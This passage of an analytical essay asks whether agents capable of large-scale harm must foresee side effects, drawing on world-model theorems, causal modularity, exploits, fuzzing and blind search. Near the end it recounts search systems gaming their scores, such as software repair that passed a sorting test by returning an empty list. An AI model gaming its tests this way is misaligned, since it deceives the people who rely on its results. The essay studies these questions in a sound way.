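So an agent that met the full definition would have to know about many rare events after all. But the definition requires the agent to choose almost optimally even between two goals that are both almost certain to fail. Nobody would notice if an operator chose wrongly between two one-in-a-million prospects, and ordinary training or experience would hardly ever correct the mistake. Agents that are good at what people actually ask for may be careless about such odds, and the theorem does not apply to them in this respect.

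### Immediate goals and single goals

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal at goals it must achieve with its next action without having a world model. If every action has the same effects, every choice is optimal whatever those effects are, so the effects can't be inferred from the agent's choices. Even when actions have different effects, the agent only needs to know which one works best for each result. For example, a sailor can know which rope raises the sail without knowing how often the rope jams.

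This suggests a gap in step 1. If an agent does its damage with a single action that starts something spreading by itself, the theorem's conclusion about long goals does not apply to that agent.

The theorem also requires an agent that can pursue many goals. For a single goal, a policy can be just a list of one action for each state. With N states and m actions, there are mᴺ such lists, so a list can carry at most N log₂ m bits of information about the world. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits. A full model of the same world has 1,900 independent probabilities, because each of the 100 combinations of state and action has 20 possible outcomes whose probabilities add up to 1. The gap widens in larger worlds. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, the list carries at most about 3,300 bits, while the model has almost 10 million probabilities.

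A perfect policy for one goal may therefore reveal very little about the agent's world, and the agent need not contain more information than that. This matters for step 2 because an agent that excels at one destructive task has shown competence at only one goal. Its success is good evidence that it knows which action to take at each stage of the task, but poor evidence that it knows what other effects those actions have.

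Richens and colleagues tested a version of their method on a small computer-generated world with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on records of between 500 and 10,000 random steps, ten agents for each length, and then estimated the probabilities of those outcomes from the agents' choices. With goals of depth 100, the average error fell from 0.156 for agents trained on 500 steps to 0.032 for those trained on 10,000. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's assumption about worst-case performance, but the method still recovered much of the model.

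An average error of 0.032 is less impressive than it sounds. The probabilities of 20 outcomes add up to 1, so the average probability in this world is 0.05, and the error is well over half of that. Asking about much longer goals hardly helped, as the error at depth 600 was 0.031. The agents' own limited experience seems to have kept the error from falling further. The researchers had also built the agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can extract a model from an agent's choices, but the claim that an agent without a built-in model must acquire one rests on the proof.

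### Losses that nobody can undo

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. This allows for damage that can in principle be reversed, such as a burnt forest, but excludes permanent losses, such as the extinction of a species. It therefore excludes the worst outcomes, such as a society collapsing for good. This too is an inference, since Richens and colleagues treat the assumption as standard and do not discuss permanent losses.

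The proof needs the assumption because it relies on repeated tries. The operator can press the pump's button 50 times because she can always return to the state where the pump is off. If pressing the button might permanently destroy the plant, she could not promise 50 tries, and the observer could not use her bets to estimate the risk. A single bet, like the one against ten coin tosses, would avoid the problem, but the observer could learn from it only if the operator would be good at destroying the plant when asked to.

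Permanent losses can matter to an agent's ordinary goals, which helps Pinker's side, because an agent that must finish a long task has a reason to avoid any accident that would stop it. But an agent can run considerable risk and still count as competent if a modest failure rate is allowed. Suppose each step of a 100-step task carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of permanent disaster, which a careful agent could avoid without doing worse at the task. The careful agent always succeeds, and a careless but otherwise perfect agent succeeds about 90.5% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰). The careless agent therefore qualifies as competent at that task with δ = 0.1, despite ignoring a disaster that would happen nearly one time in ten.

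Whether the agent achieves a goal depends only on the states it passes through before it finishes, so the task does not penalise the careless agent for a disaster that comes later. A poison that takes twenty years to reach the groundwater, for example, would not lower the agent's success rate on any goal that ends sooner.

### Randomness and hidden states

The agents in the 2025 theorem never act at random and always see the whole state of their world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops both assumptions. It requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that picked a side of every bet by coin toss would have a failure rate of at most one half, and its choices would reveal nothing about the world. Its error bound is also looser. With 50 tries and δ = 0.1, the bound allows an error of about 0.12 for a transition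 of probability 0.5, and about 0.037 for one of probability 0.001, which is 37 times the probability.

Cifuentes also shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough to prove the result. The original proof uses goals with a vast number of alternatives, because it lists every order in which the successes and failures could come. An agent could therefore have a narrower range of abilities than the 2025 theorem assumes and still necessarily have a world model, although its goals would have to be long.

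Even an agent that cannot see the state of its world must know how the world works, because the goals refer to the true states whether or not the agent can see them. To satisfy the test goals, the agent needs knowledge only for its opening bet, since it can then wander at random until it has made the required number of tries. It might achieve a goal without ever finding out.

Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals refer only to what the agent observes. In a world where every state looks the same, an agent can then be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities. By inference, this is a serious gap in step 2, because people often judge agents by what appears on a screen or in a report. A manager whose targets concern the readings inside a factory can meet them all without knowing what the factory does to a river downstream. He would need to find out if he also had a target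 for the fish in the river.

### Only what the tasks test

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, uses a more realistic measure of competence. The agent has to do well on average over a collection of tasks, but may do badly on a few. He treats each task as a bet on whether something will happen if the agent takes certain actions. If the event has a 90% chance, an agent that always bets against it has a regret of 0.89, where 1 is total failure. If the chance is 51%, an agent that always bets against it has a regret of only 0.04. An agent with low average regret must therefore get most of the clear cases right, but it can still get the close ones wrong.

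A bet at even odds shows only which side of 50% the agent's estimate falls on. An agent will correctly bet against a one-in-a-thousand accident whether it puts the risk at zero or at 40%. To recover the estimate, Nayebi has the agent compare the event with lotteries whose chances are known, much as with the coin tosses in the pump example. Even then, guaranteeing a typical error of 0.001 or less would require an average regret below about one in two million.

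An agent can also keep its average regret low while failing rare tasks. If one task in a thousand concerns harm to bystanders, failing all of those tasks adds only 0.001 to the average. Nayebi states that competence forces an agent to make only the distinctions its tasks test. Likewise, an agent has to remember only what its tasks require. Two fields may look identical today although a farmer sprayed one last week. An agent that must say which field is safe for bees has to remember the spraying, but one that must only say which field will yield more barley may be able to forget it.

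He recovers the kind of causal knowledge that foresight needs. When choosing an action counts as an intervention, his theorem for fully observed worlds recovers the probability of each next state given do(action), which an agent needs to decide what to do. The theorem does not in general recover counterfactuals, such as whether a patient who died after one treatment would have lived with the other. A court may need that kind of knowledge to decide whom to blame.

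Predicting the effects of one's own actions still takes less knowledge than understanding the world. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can perform perfectly at every goal without knowing which of two simultaneous conditions causes the other. An operator might know that closing a valve leads to both high pressure and a warning light, but not that the pressure turns on the light. Her predictions would be correct until somebody disconnected the light. The 2024 theorem assumes good performance after changes of that sort, which requires strictly more knowledge than good performance at new goals in an unchanged world.

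### Models of part of the world

An agent does not need to model every action either. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the theorem for agents that are competent only with actions that achieve their intended results. For example, a situation affords picking up a block if the robot hand is beside it, but not if the hand is across the room. The theorem shows that such an agent's choices must encode an accurate model of the pairs of situations and actions where the action works, but it guarantees nothing about other pairs.

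Considering fewer actions can make an agent more effective. If a task takes five steps and the agent considers 100 possible actions at each, it has 10 billion sequences to search. If it considers only the 10 actions likely to be useful, it has 100,000. Khetarpal and colleagues tested this with a language model that predicted the results of a simulated robot arm's moves. They compared a search over all moves with a search limited to moves the language model classified as possible. With three blocks on the table, the unrestricted search never found a solution within its limits, while the restricted one finished the task in five steps on average. With five blocks, the restricted search scored 1.56 in the simulator and the unrestricted one 0.79. There were only four runs of each, and the scores varied a good deal.

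The theorem doesn't show that such an agent would miss the side effects of the actions it considers. Its model predicts the whole next state after each of those actions, so if the state includes bees, the model predicts what happens to them. Khetarpal and colleagues mention another kind of partial model, which predicts only some parts of the state and so could leave out the bees. Whether an agent can ignore parts of the world without doing worse at its task depends on the causal structure of its environment.

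### Effects that an agent could be told to produce

The 2025 theorem covers side effects only because its definition of competence already includes them. A general agent must be able to pursue every goal that people can state in terms of the world's states. If those states include dead bees, one such goal is to kill bees and another is to reach the harvest without killing any. An agent that could do both well would have to know what its spray does to bees, even if nobody ever mentioned bees to it.

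This suggests a criterion for step 2, that an agent must model any effect it could competently produce when told to. "Competently" means that the agent can make the effect happen more or less often, as instructed, over goals with many steps, and do nearly as well as anyone could. One lucky success or the right choice of a single action is not enough. The criterion is an inference from the theorems taken together, though Nayebi's point about what the tasks test comes close to it.

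The criterion separates the planner who sets out to bring down a country from the programmer with her software flaw. Both may be able to do a lot of damage, but only the planner's abilities imply that he knows what it would affect. He knows enough about hospitals, food and government to cut off any one of them and spare the others, so he must have a model of each. If someone told the programmer to shut down offices but keep every hospital running, she would not know how.

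To judge a dangerous agent's foresight, one has to ask, for each serious side effect, whether the agent could cause it on purpose or avoid it on request. The size of the harm the agent can do is weak evidence of its foresight. Pinker's argument is strong for an agent that could take on almost any task in its world, since few side effects would then lie outside its abilities. It is much weaker for an agent whose power comes from doing one thing extremely well.

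Failing the test doesn't prove ignorance. A beekeeper may know exactly what a certain spray does to bees and be unable to spray a field. Richens and colleagues note that their method can underestimate what an agent knows if, for example, the agent is bad at planning. Agents that have read widely may know about many effects they couldn't competently produce, and the theorems don't rule that out.

Passing the test doesn't prove that the agent will think of the effect in time, either. Richens and colleagues caution that their theorem shows that the agent's policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. An agent that could keep the hospitals running if told to might never consider them when its instructions mention only the offices.

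## Acting effectively with knowledge of only part of a system

A man can know that turning a tap waters his beans without knowing where the water comes from or who else drinks it. Causal knowledge is often partial in this way, and a person can use one part without having the others. An agent with a partial model can therefore be effective, which is a problem for step 2, the claim that the model an agent uses to cause harm also covers the side effects.

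### How a causal model divides into pieces

In a causal model, each variable has its own piece, which gives its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes. Multiplying the pieces gives the probability of any complete state of the system:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ | paᵢ)

Here paᵢ stands for the values of the direct causes of Xᵢ. If someone sets a variable Xⱼ to the value x, its usual causes no longer affect it. Its piece therefore drops out, and the others stay as they were:

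P(x₁, …, xₙ | do(Xⱼ = x)) = ∏_{i≠j} P(xᵢ | paᵢ), for states in which xⱼ = x

This is the truncated factorisation, which *Verifying formulas for interventional distributions* (2026) credits to the computer scientist Judea Pearl and, under other names, to several statisticians and philosophers. It follows that nobody needs the whole model to find the effect of X on Y. It is enough to know the direct causes of X, written z below, and average over them:

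P(y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

*Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs* (2013) calls this the adjustment formula for parents, a parent being a direct cause.

Suppose half of all headaches are severe, and people take a pill for 80% of severe headaches and 20% of mild ones. Suppose also that severe headaches clear up within two hours 50% of the time with the pill and 20% without it, and mild ones 90% of the time with it and 70% without it. Then 58% of people who take the pill recover, compared with 60% of those who don't, so the pill looks useless. But severity affects who takes the pill, so to find the pill's effect we have to average the recovery rates over the severity of all headaches. That gives 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70% if everyone takes the pill, written do(pill), and 45% if no one does, written do(no pill).

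The calculation uses no information about what the pill does to the stomach. The full model has a factor for stomach bleeding, but the probabilities of bleeding and not bleeding add up to 1, so the factor disappears when we sum over both outcomes. *Bayesian estimation of causal effects from observational categorical data* (2025) notes that one can remove any irrelevant variable this way.

The method needs a record of severity, because a hidden common cause can make it impossible to work out the effect from records. A doctor who can experiment doesn't need that record. If she tosses a coin to decide who gets the pill, severity no longer affects who takes it, and she can compare the two groups.

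Removing one piece of a model and keeping the others makes sense only if the pieces are also separate in the world. Jonas Peters, Dominik Janzing and Bernhard Schölkopf call this idea the principle of independent causal mechanisms and put it at the centre of their 2017 textbook, *Elements of Causal Inference*. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) divides it into two claims, that changing one mechanism does not change the others, and that knowing one gives no information about the others. The variables can still be closely related. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) makes the second claim precise by representing each mechanism as a string of bits. If the mechanisms are independent, compressing the strings together saves no space over compressing them separately.

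If this were strictly true, an agent that knew exactly how its action achieved its goal could infer nothing about how the action did anything else. But *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) treats the principle as a conjecture about nature that goes beyond the modularity causal models assume, and there seem to be exceptions. A farmer who knows only that a spray kills beetles can infer little about its effect on bees, but if he knows that it kills beetles by attacking their nerves, he should worry about the bees, which have similar nerves. Step 2 is therefore more plausible when the agent knows how its action achieves the goal and the side effect comes about in the same way.

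### A choice that reveals nothing about a side effect

Suppose an agent controls an action D with three settings. D affects a target T, which the agent wants, and a side effect S. T and S do not affect each other.

| Setting of D | P(T given do(D)) | P(S given do(D)) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0 |
| Medium | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| High | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The model is P(t, s | do(D = d)) = P(t | d) P(s | d), and summing over S leaves only P(t | d). An agent that values only T will choose the high setting, which works 90% of the time. It would make the same choice, with zero regret, if S never happened at any setting or always happened at the high one. Someone watching it could not tell whether it thinks S is impossible, thinks S is certain or has never heard of S. In the theorems on world models, an observer learns what an agent knows by changing the situation until the agent's choice changes, but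 no change to the probabilities of S would change this agent's choice.

An agent that cares about S would have to know those figures. Suppose it gains 1 if T happens and loses c if S happens. The high setting is then worth 0.9 − 0.3c, the medium setting 0.6 − 0.01c and the low setting 0.2. The high setting is best if c is below about 1.03, the medium if c is between 1.03 and 40, and the low if c is more than 40. An agent that minded S slightly more than it wanted T would therefore accept a 60% chance of success instead of 90% to cut the risk from 30% to 1%. An observer who knew that c was 10 and saw the agent choose the medium setting could infer that it thought the high setting at least three percentage points riskier than the medium one.

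*A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (Kori and Russo, 2026) gives a more general version of this condition. A world model can support causal reasoning only if the variables that jointly drive its predictions and the agent's utility are available to it. In the paper's example, a robot has to push a red block into a goal area without undesired collisions, so its model must cover collisions.

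### Writing an exploit

An exploit is input or code that uses a flaw in a program to make it do something its owner does not want. Writing one takes detailed causal knowledge. The writer has to know what the program does with its input, where it stores the results and what its programmers forgot to check, and often has to predict how it will respond to input nobody has tried. But this knowledge is only about what happens inside the computer, and does not include the people who depend on it.

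The philosopher James Woodward's account of modularity in *What Is a Mechanism?* (2002) helps explain why such narrow knowledge is enough. He calls a system modular if it is possible in principle to change how one part behaves without changing how the others behave. For example, greasing a ramp reduces the friction on a block sliding down it but does not affect the pull of gravity. In *Mechanistic Explanation* (2013), he adds that we can move a module from one setting to another and expect it to work the same way.

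Software engineers create modularity deliberately. They design a program to run the same way on a library's computer as on a hospital's, so an exploit that works on one will usually work on the other. Suppose an exploit takes control of 95% of the machines that have the flaw it targets. Then P(takeover | do(exploit)) is 0.95 in both places. P(someone dies | takeover) is practically zero in the library and may be substantial in the hospital, but the exploit's writer doesn't need to know that to succeed. She won't learn it by testing the exploit on her own machines either, since no patients depend on them.

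Some attackers do need to know who depends on a machine. A criminal who locks a hospital's computers for ransom is counting on the hospital's need for them. A spy who wants one ministry's secrets has to learn how its staff work and which machines matter. An attacker who only wants to control as many computers as possible needs neither kind of knowledge. Step 2 is therefore more plausible for a targeted attack than for an indiscriminate one, though the indiscriminate attack will probably hurt more bystanders.

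### Aspirin before 1971

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone could explain how it relieved pain, so they understood even less about the system they were acting on than the exploit writer did. The German company Bayer began selling the drug in 1899. In 1971 the British pharmacologist John Vane showed that it blocks the body's production of prostaglandins, which make nerves more sensitive to pain, among other effects.

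Woodward uses aspirin's effect on headaches as an example of a causal relationship that people can observe while knowing little else about it. On his account, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y in at least some circumstances. A doctor can learn that aspirin relieves headaches by giving people the pill, without knowing how it works or what else it does.

However, someone who knows only that an action works is likely to see it fail unexpectedly when conditions change. Woodward points out that a chain of causes is no more stable than its least stable link, so the overall relationship usually breaks down more easily than any one step. For example, if each of four links would independently hold in 90% of unfamiliar situations, the whole chain would hold in only about 66% of them. This gives some support to step 1 for agents that must succeed in many different circumstances.

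Vane's discovery also helped explain why aspirin can damage the stomach. Prostaglandins protect the stomach lining, so a drug that blocks them can cause bleeding there. Doctors had already seen this damage inside patients' stomachs by the late 1930s, but knowing the mechanism gave them a reason to expect the same trouble from other painkillers that worked the same way. Like the farmer who knows about insect nerves, they could predict a side effect because it came from the same mechanism as the effect they wanted.

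Researchers could not predict every side effect of aspirin from its effect on prostaglandins. In the early 1980s they linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness that mostly affects children recovering from flu or chickenpox. They found the link by comparing children who had the illness with children who did not, which required no theory about prostaglandins. Doctors could learn about aspirin's side effects this way because people took it year after year and most of them came to no harm. The same method could not work for an action whose first bad result was a catastrophe.

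### Weak links and slow effects

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) gave a general reason to expect partial knowledge to be useful. Simon argued that many complex systems, natural and social, are "nearly decomposable", meaning that the parts of a subsystem affect one another strongly but affect other subsystems only weakly. Each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends only on their aggregate behavior.

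His example is a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms are good insulators, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room will be about equally warm after several hours, and the whole building will be after several days. If differences between cubicles halve every hour and differences between rooms halve every day, then after three hours the differences between cubicles have fallen to an eighth of their original size, but those between rooms are still at 92% of theirs. After a week, the differences between rooms are below 1%.

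Someone who lights a stove for an hour needs to know only about her own room, but if she keeps it burning all week, she will heat everybody else's too. The separation between subsystems lets an agent act on local knowledge, but it also tends to slow the effects that cross from one subsystem to another, so the agent may achieve its goal and stop paying attention before they appear.

Simon's point about the long run gives more support to step 2. Distant parts of a system respond only to aggregates, so predicting the effect on another room takes one thermometer rather than one in every cubicle. Similarly, an exploit writer wouldn't need to know the layout of a single ward to foresee that shutting down hospital computers would endanger patients. She could easily acquire the missing knowledge if she had a reason to look for it.

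Simon also proposes an "empty world hypothesis", that most things are only weakly connected with most other things, so a tolerable description can leave out nearly all possible interactions. If so, most actions have few side effects that matter. But he makes an exception for consumption, which has strong links to most other parts of an economy. Electricity, payment systems and widely used software are probably exceptions too. An accident is more likely to reach civilization scale through something this widely connected.

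Weak connections can also have large effects. *Simon on complexity* (2013), a post on a philosophy blog, notes that non-linearity is a problem for near-decomposability. Simon's building is a linear system, so a small flow of heat through a wall makes a small difference next door. But if the neighbour keeps fireworks, the heat may do nothing for days and then set them off. Woodward's account of modularity allows for cases like this. In one of his examples, striking a match lights it only if there is oxygen, but a lit match starts a fire in the same way however it was lit. The two steps are separate, but someone who knows only one of them can still be badly surprised by their combined effect.

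### Causes that cannot be separated

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, argues that real causes often are not modular. She mainly disputes the claim that every effect in a system has its own cause, which can change that effect without changing anything else. Her counterexample is a toaster. When the toast is done, a lever moves, which pushes the rack open and breaks the electrical circuit. The rack is bolted to the lever, so nothing in the working toaster moves only the rack. Removing the bolts would create a different machine, so it would not show that the original is modular. She also objects that if every system were modular, nobody could build a bomb that was impossible to defuse.

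The truncated factorisation relies on the slightly different assumption that a similar system could exist with one mechanism replaced and the rest unchanged. Cartwright sees no grounds for assuming that such a system could always exist, but she does not pursue that question in the paper.

Daniel Hausman, one of the philosophers Cartwright criticises, replies that two effects with an obvious common cause rarely share every condition that could help or disturb them. Cartwright answers that a disturbance usually breaks the connection between cause and effect, whereas Hausman needs something that adjusts the effect and leaves the connection intact. In *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition* (1999), Hausman and Woodward defend a related principle, roughly that once we know a variable's direct causes, nothing except its own effects can tell us more about it. They argue that this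 principle is implicit in the idea that people can use causes to manipulate effects. In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004), they concede that Cartwright's later comments had exposed gaps in their argument, and they reconstruct it.

By 2013, Woodward treated modularity as a matter of degree and as a feature of our descriptions rather than of the systems themselves. A description of the brain in terms of emotion and judgement might not be modular, while one in terms of neurons might be much more modular. On that view, Cartwright can be right about toasters and the exploit writer can still rely on the modularity of software.

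Given Cartwright's objection, step 2 still holds for harms that the agent can see and cannot separate from its goal. A company that drains a marsh to build houses knows that the marsh is gone. But an inseparable effect can also be invisible. Burning coal produces heat and carbon dioxide in the same reaction, yet people heated their homes with coal for centuries before anyone knew that the gas could warm the planet.

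Another of her arguments supports step 2 for some hidden effects. She says that to predict what manipulating a cause will achieve, we need to know its influence on the target by every route. For example, giving patients a medicine puts a drug into their bodies but also makes them feel cared for, which may help them recover. So an agent, like the apple farmer who depends on bees, has to account for any side effect that helps or hinders its goal, unless it has already measured the total effect directly. A trial that compares a headache pill with a dummy pill and records only headaches will measure the drug's effect on headaches but miss any stomach bleeding.

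A lack of modularity would not improve foresight in general, though. Woodward discusses a hypothetical gene network in which disabling one gene reorganises the rest, removing some links and creating others. In such a system, an agent with only local knowledge would often fail at its own goal, which supports step 1. But even an agent with an excellent model of the undisturbed network would be wrong about the side effects of disturbing it.

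### Opponents who react

The best objection to the exploit example is that people are not like software. Woodward thinks many mechanisms in physics and molecular biology are modular, but even he finds much less evidence of modularity in psychology. A group that loses money to an attacker may call the police, warn others, change its habits or ask its government to retaliate. A long campaign against people therefore involves many modules, including law, finance and politics, and an agent that understands only one of them will probably fail.

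We can add this to the earlier example by supposing that S is an event that makes the authorities stop the agent. The agent has ten targets, can try each as often as it likes, and fails if S happens before it has finished. T and S are independent at any given setting.

| Setting of D | Chance that one try works | Chance of completing the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 100% |
| Medium | 60% | 85% |
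| High | 90% | 2% |

At the medium setting, for instance, the agent hits a target without triggering S on 59.4% of tries and triggers S on 1%. Its chance of hitting the target before it triggers S is 0.594/0.604, or about 98%, and its chance of doing so ten times is about 85%. The settings now rank in the reverse order. A patient agent will choose the low setting, which takes about 50 tries, and an agent in a hurry may prefer the medium one, which takes about 17. Both need a fair idea of the figures for S, because an agent that ignored them would choose the high setting and nearly always fail.

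This objection supports step 2 for harms that provoke a reaction, provided that the reaction reaches the agent before it has finished. It gives much less support when the harm takes a single blow. If the agent has one target and one try, and fails if S happens on that try, the high setting gives it a 63% chance of success and the medium setting 59%. An agent that believed S was impossible would still be right to choose the high setting. The objection also gives little support for harms that nobody can trace to the agent, since those may never provoke a reaction against it.

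Even in a long campaign, the agent may learn very little about S. It might learn from experience that the high setting gets it stopped three times in ten but never find out why, just as doctors knew that aspirin worked without knowing the reason. It may also be able to predict a reaction without being able to predict the harm behind it. A factory owner who dumps waste in a river may know exactly how much he can dump before an inspector comes, but have no idea what smaller amounts do to the people who drink the water.

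## Search that succeeds without understanding

The doctors who prescribed aspirin before 1971 had a very small causal model, but trial and error can succeed with no model at all. Suppose a bakery owner who knows nothing about baking wants a better loaf. He rolls dice to make small changes to the amounts of flour, water, yeast and salt in his recipe, bakes ten versions and asks his customers which they like best. Then he makes ten random variations on the winner and repeats the process. After a few months he will probably have a good recipe without knowing what yeast does.

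This is blind search, which generates variants, scores them, keeps the best and repeats. All the knowledge in it comes from the test, which here is the customers' choices, because the baker's dice supply only variety. Choosing one loaf out of ten gives at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits of information, so twenty rounds give at most about 66 bits, all of them about which bread people like. If people like salt, the bread will become saltier and their blood pressure may rise, but the baker won't find out because his test doesn't measure blood pressure.

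If blind search could find a way to damage a whole society, step 1 of the argument would fail, because the agent would have no rich causal model. It would also have no basis for foreseeing side effects.

### Rewarding partial success

Fuzzing tests software by feeding it a huge number of random inputs until one causes a crash, which reveals a flaw that programmers can fix. Suppose a program rejects any input that doesn't begin with a particular four-byte value. Each byte has 256 possible values, so a fuzzer that guesses all four at once needs about 4.3 billion (256⁴) tries on average.

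If the program checks one byte at a time and the fuzzer can detect how far each input gets, the fuzzer can vary the first byte until that byte passes, then keep it and move on to the second. Each byte takes 256 tries on average, so all four take 1,024. If the fuzzer also picks at random which of the four bytes to change, it wastes three-quarters of its tries, but it still needs only about 4,100.

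| Bytes to match | Average tries, all at once | Average tries, one byte at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 256 |
| 2 | 65,536 | 512 |
| 4 | 4.3 billion | 1,024 |
| 8 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 2,048 |
| 14 | 5.2 × 10³³ | 3,584 |

The second fuzzer understands the program no better than the first. It does better because its test gives credit for partial success.

*Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014), by the security researcher Michal Zalewski, shows how far search without understanding can go. Zalewski gave his fuzzer, afl-fuzz, a text file containing only the word "hello" and had it feed altered copies to a program that opens images in JPEG, a common photo format. The program rejected them, but the fuzzer recorded which parts of the program's code each copy caused to run. Within about a millisecond it had found a first byte that made slightly different code run, although the program still rejected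 the file. The fuzzer kept that version and varied it further. After about six hours on an eight-core computer, and several hundred million runs, it produced a valid image, a blank grey strip 3 pixels wide and 784 pixels tall.

The fuzzer keeps many files as starting points, not just the best one. AFL++'s *Technical Details*, the documentation for a later version, explains that it adds any input that triggers new behaviour to a queue, so it can explore several features of a format at the same time.

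The people who wrote the program that opens JPEG files understood the format, and their knowledge was in its code. The fuzzer used this knowledge without any representation of what a picture is or of the program's users. It had already found several security flaws in image-reading software when Zalewski announced it in *(kind of) new tool* (2014).

The method fails when a program responds the same way to a nearly correct input as to a completely wrong one. Zalewski's example is a program that checks a whole 14-character password in a single step. Guessing it at a billion tries a second would take more than ten million times the age of the universe. To get past such checks reliably, he wrote, a fuzzer would have to understand the program "on a wholly different level".

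### The cost of the next discovery

In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) analysed more than four years of processor time spent fuzzing almost 300 programs. They found that doubling the number of machines halves the time needed to find the same flaws again, but that finding each additional flaw in a fixed time takes exponentially more machines.

This happens because some flaws are much rarer than others. Suppose one input in a thousand triggers a program's most common flaw, one in ten thousand triggers the next, and each further flaw is ten times rarer than the last. By the earlier formula for many small chances, a million tries will almost certainly find the first three flaws, and will have a 63% chance of finding the fourth and a 10% chance of finding the fifth. On average, a million tries will find about 3.7 flaws, ten million about 4.7, and a hundred million about 5.7.

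Böhme and Falk give a hypothetical case in which Google finds no more flaws with 25,000 machines, so it uses 2.5 million for a month, finds five critical flaws and fixes them. By their estimate, an attacker with 5 million machines would then have at most about a 15% chance of finding another in a month, and one with 250 million machines would find five at most. They got these figures by rescaling the times in their data, not by running experiments on that many machines. They assumed that doubling the machines doubles the tries and that all machines share every discovery at once. They consider this optimistic, so the number of machines actually needed should be higher.

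Practitioners who discussed the results with the researchers replied that a better fuzzer can greatly reduce the computing needed. One noted that a fuzzer that knows a file format's grammar gets further into a program with a fraction of it. So a searcher looking for rare results has good reason to acquire some understanding, which modestly supports step 1. But knowledge of a file format, like the exploit writer's knowledge, covers only what happens inside the computer.

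### Designs that nobody can explain

Even the person who runs a blind search can find its result hard to understand. In the mid-1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved an electronic circuit on a chip whose wiring can be changed by loading new settings, as he describes in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997). The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. According to McDaniel's slides about the experiment, which have the same title, the circuit could use only a 10 × 10 corner of the chip, and 1,800 bits specified each design.

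*Creatures from primordial silicone*, a magazine article, describes telling the tones apart as a task that seemed impossible for a human designer. The chip's logic gates switch in billionths of a second, while each cycle of the tones lasts a tenth of a millisecond or more, and the circuit had no clock to measure time. There are about 10⁵⁴² possible strings of 1,800 bits, far too many to try them all. Thompson's system instead loaded each candidate onto the real chip, measured how well it separated the tones and bred new candidates from the better ones. *evolvable hardware*, a later recollection of the work, reports that the circuit did the task well after about 3,500 rounds.

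In the final circuit, some cells had no connections that would normally let them affect the output, yet the circuit performed worse when those cells were held at a constant value. The search had used physical properties of the chip that engineers usually avoid relying on. It could do so because its test measured what the chip actually did, whatever the cause. The test did not measure whether the circuit would work on any other chip.

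Other evolved circuits have been just as hard to explain. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reports that the researchers Bird and Layzell evolved oscillators, circuits that produce a regular signal, and then had difficulty understanding how many of these circuits produced it.

So a searcher's success is not good evidence of understanding, even when what it finds is sophisticated. Someone who saw only Thompson's finished circuit might reasonably conclude that a brilliant engineer had designed it.

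### People improving a wheel

In 2019 Maxime Derex, who studies cultural evolution, and his colleagues reported an experiment on whether people can improve a device in a similar way. Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* describes how French students tried to make a wheel roll faster down a one-metre track by moving four weights along its spokes. The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts, and the next student in the chain saw the results of the last two.

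The average speed rose from 123.6 metres an hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth, which cut the time to travel the metre from about 29 seconds to about 25. The best possible speed was 154 metres an hour, so the chains achieved about 73% of the possible improvement. After their attempts, the students predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. They got about 4.6 right on average in the first generation and 4.5 in the fifth. "They had no clue about why it works", Derex told the magazine.

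In another 14 chains, the students could also write down a theory for the next person, but this did little to improve the wheel's speed or their understanding. Students who inherited a partly correct theory, such as one that covered the wheel's inertia but not its centre of mass, tended to stop looking for improvements the theory left out. Derex's remark that they "get stuck with a partially correct solution" also applies to foresight, because an agent with a model of one cause may pay less attention to the others than an agent with no model.

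In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, a French team disputes the finding about understanding. They point out that every question in Derex's test offered "no difference" as a third answer, which was always wrong. Anyone who assumed that the three answers would come up equally often would have chosen it about a third of the time, and could not have scored much above 6.7 out of 10. When the team repeated the experiment without that option, understanding rose along with speed.

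Högberg, Lombard and colleagues ran a third version with 90 people in Gothenburg, described in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (2024). The wheels again became faster. Scores on the test of paired wheels did not correlate with speed, but the written theories improved over the first four generations, and better theories went with faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues consider the test flawed because participants practise building wheels but are then asked to compare them. The participants' search was not really blind either. Olivier Morin, a researcher quoted by Scientific American, observes that the students avoided arrangements that would obviously slow the wheel.

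These objections seriously weaken the claim that the students learned nothing, but they do less to defend step 2. Whatever the participants came to understand was about speed. If the faster wheels had been wearing out the track, nobody in the three experiments would have had a reason to notice until the wear slowed a wheel down.

### What a score leaves out

When a score leaves something out, search can produce results that nobody wanted. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers who evolve programs and designs on computers. In one, Karl Sims scored simulated creatures on their average speed over ten seconds, hoping they would learn to walk. They evolved to be tall and rigid, and scored well by falling over. In another, a system for repairing software had to fix a faulty program for sorting lists of numbers.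 The test checked that no number in the output was out of order, so the system made the program return an empty list.

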